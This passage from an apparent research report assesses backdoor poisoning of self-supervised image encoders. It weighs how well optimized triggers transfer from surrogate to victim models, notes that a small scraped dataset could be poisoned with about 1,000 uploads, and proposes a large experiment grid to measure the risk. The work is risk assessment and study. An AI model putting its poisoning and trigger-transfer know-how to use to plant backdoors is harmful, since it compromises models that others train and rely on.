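Encoders trained on overlapping data aren't fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 30% unless they all succeeded or failed together.

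The risk may also be understated because so few attacks have been tested. BLTO supplies nearly all the evidence on optimized triggers, and its main transfer tests use one surrogate at a time. An average over a few academic attempts is a poor guide to the best attack a determined person could find. For adversarial perturbations, results from a single surrogate can be misleadingly low. In Jalwana and colleagues' tests with two-class models, the accuracy drop was 21% with one substitute model and 34% with three. None of the papers considered here shows the same for backdoor triggers, but an assessor shouldn't treat a score from one surrogate as an upper limit.

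The arguments that BLTO's published rates overstate the risk are stronger for large, broadly collected datasets. They mainly concern whether an attacker can recreate the test conditions, which would probably be difficult on a $1,000 budget, judging by the 2023 figures. The arguments are much weaker for a dataset of 100,000 images from a few open sources, where 1,000 uploads would make up 1% of the data. For such a dataset, BLTO's published rates are a reasonable estimate of what could happen, and a better attack might exceed them.

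### A study that would narrow the range

A more decisive study would test triggers optimized on every surrogate against every victim. Six setups would be enough to include current encoders: a ResNet-50 trained separately with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, and a vision transformer trained separately with SimCLR, DINO and masked autoencoding. Using SimCLR on both networks would isolate the effect of architecture. This would give 36 surrogate-victim pairs, including six in which both have the same setup.

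The researchers should tune every trigger before training any victim and publish a digital fingerprint of each generator file, so that nobody can replace a trigger after seeing the results. With five target classes and three repetitions, the grid requires 540 poisoned encoders at a single poisoning rate. Each repetition should use a newly trained generator and a newly trained victim, since either could produce an unusual result. The controls require only 18 clean encoders, three per setup, because the same ones can serve for every trigger and target class.

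Poisoning several classes in one encoder, each with its own trigger, would mean training fewer encoders. Chen and colleagues did this with their patch attack on SimSiam, and the success rate was 92.7% to 94.3% with four target classes, compared with 97.1% for one. But adding targets raises the total share of poisoned data and may make the triggers compete, so the researchers would need to check some results with single-target encoders.

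The number of repetitions depends on how much scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

encoders, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For a five-point difference, that means six encoders per group if s is 3 points, but 63 if s is 10. Target classes could easily produce the larger spread, as they did in the early tests with fixed patches. Comparing matched and mismatched surrogates on the same target class would remove much of it.

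Testing poisoning rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05% would connect the published tests with the web-scale estimates. The researchers could run the full grid at one rate and test the others on a few mismatched pairs. In a separate experiment, they should add or remove clean images to independently vary the number of poisoned images, their share of the dataset and their share of the target class. This would show which of the three an assessor should carry over from a small dataset to a large one.

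Researchers could use the same encoders to test predictors of transfer. They would record the surrogate's score on its own setup, its CKA similarity to each victim and the alignment of their gradients, then fit a model to part of the grid. They should hold out whole methods and networks for testing, for example every result that involves DINO. A predictor that could forecast those results would be the first with direct evidence that it works on an encoder like the team's.
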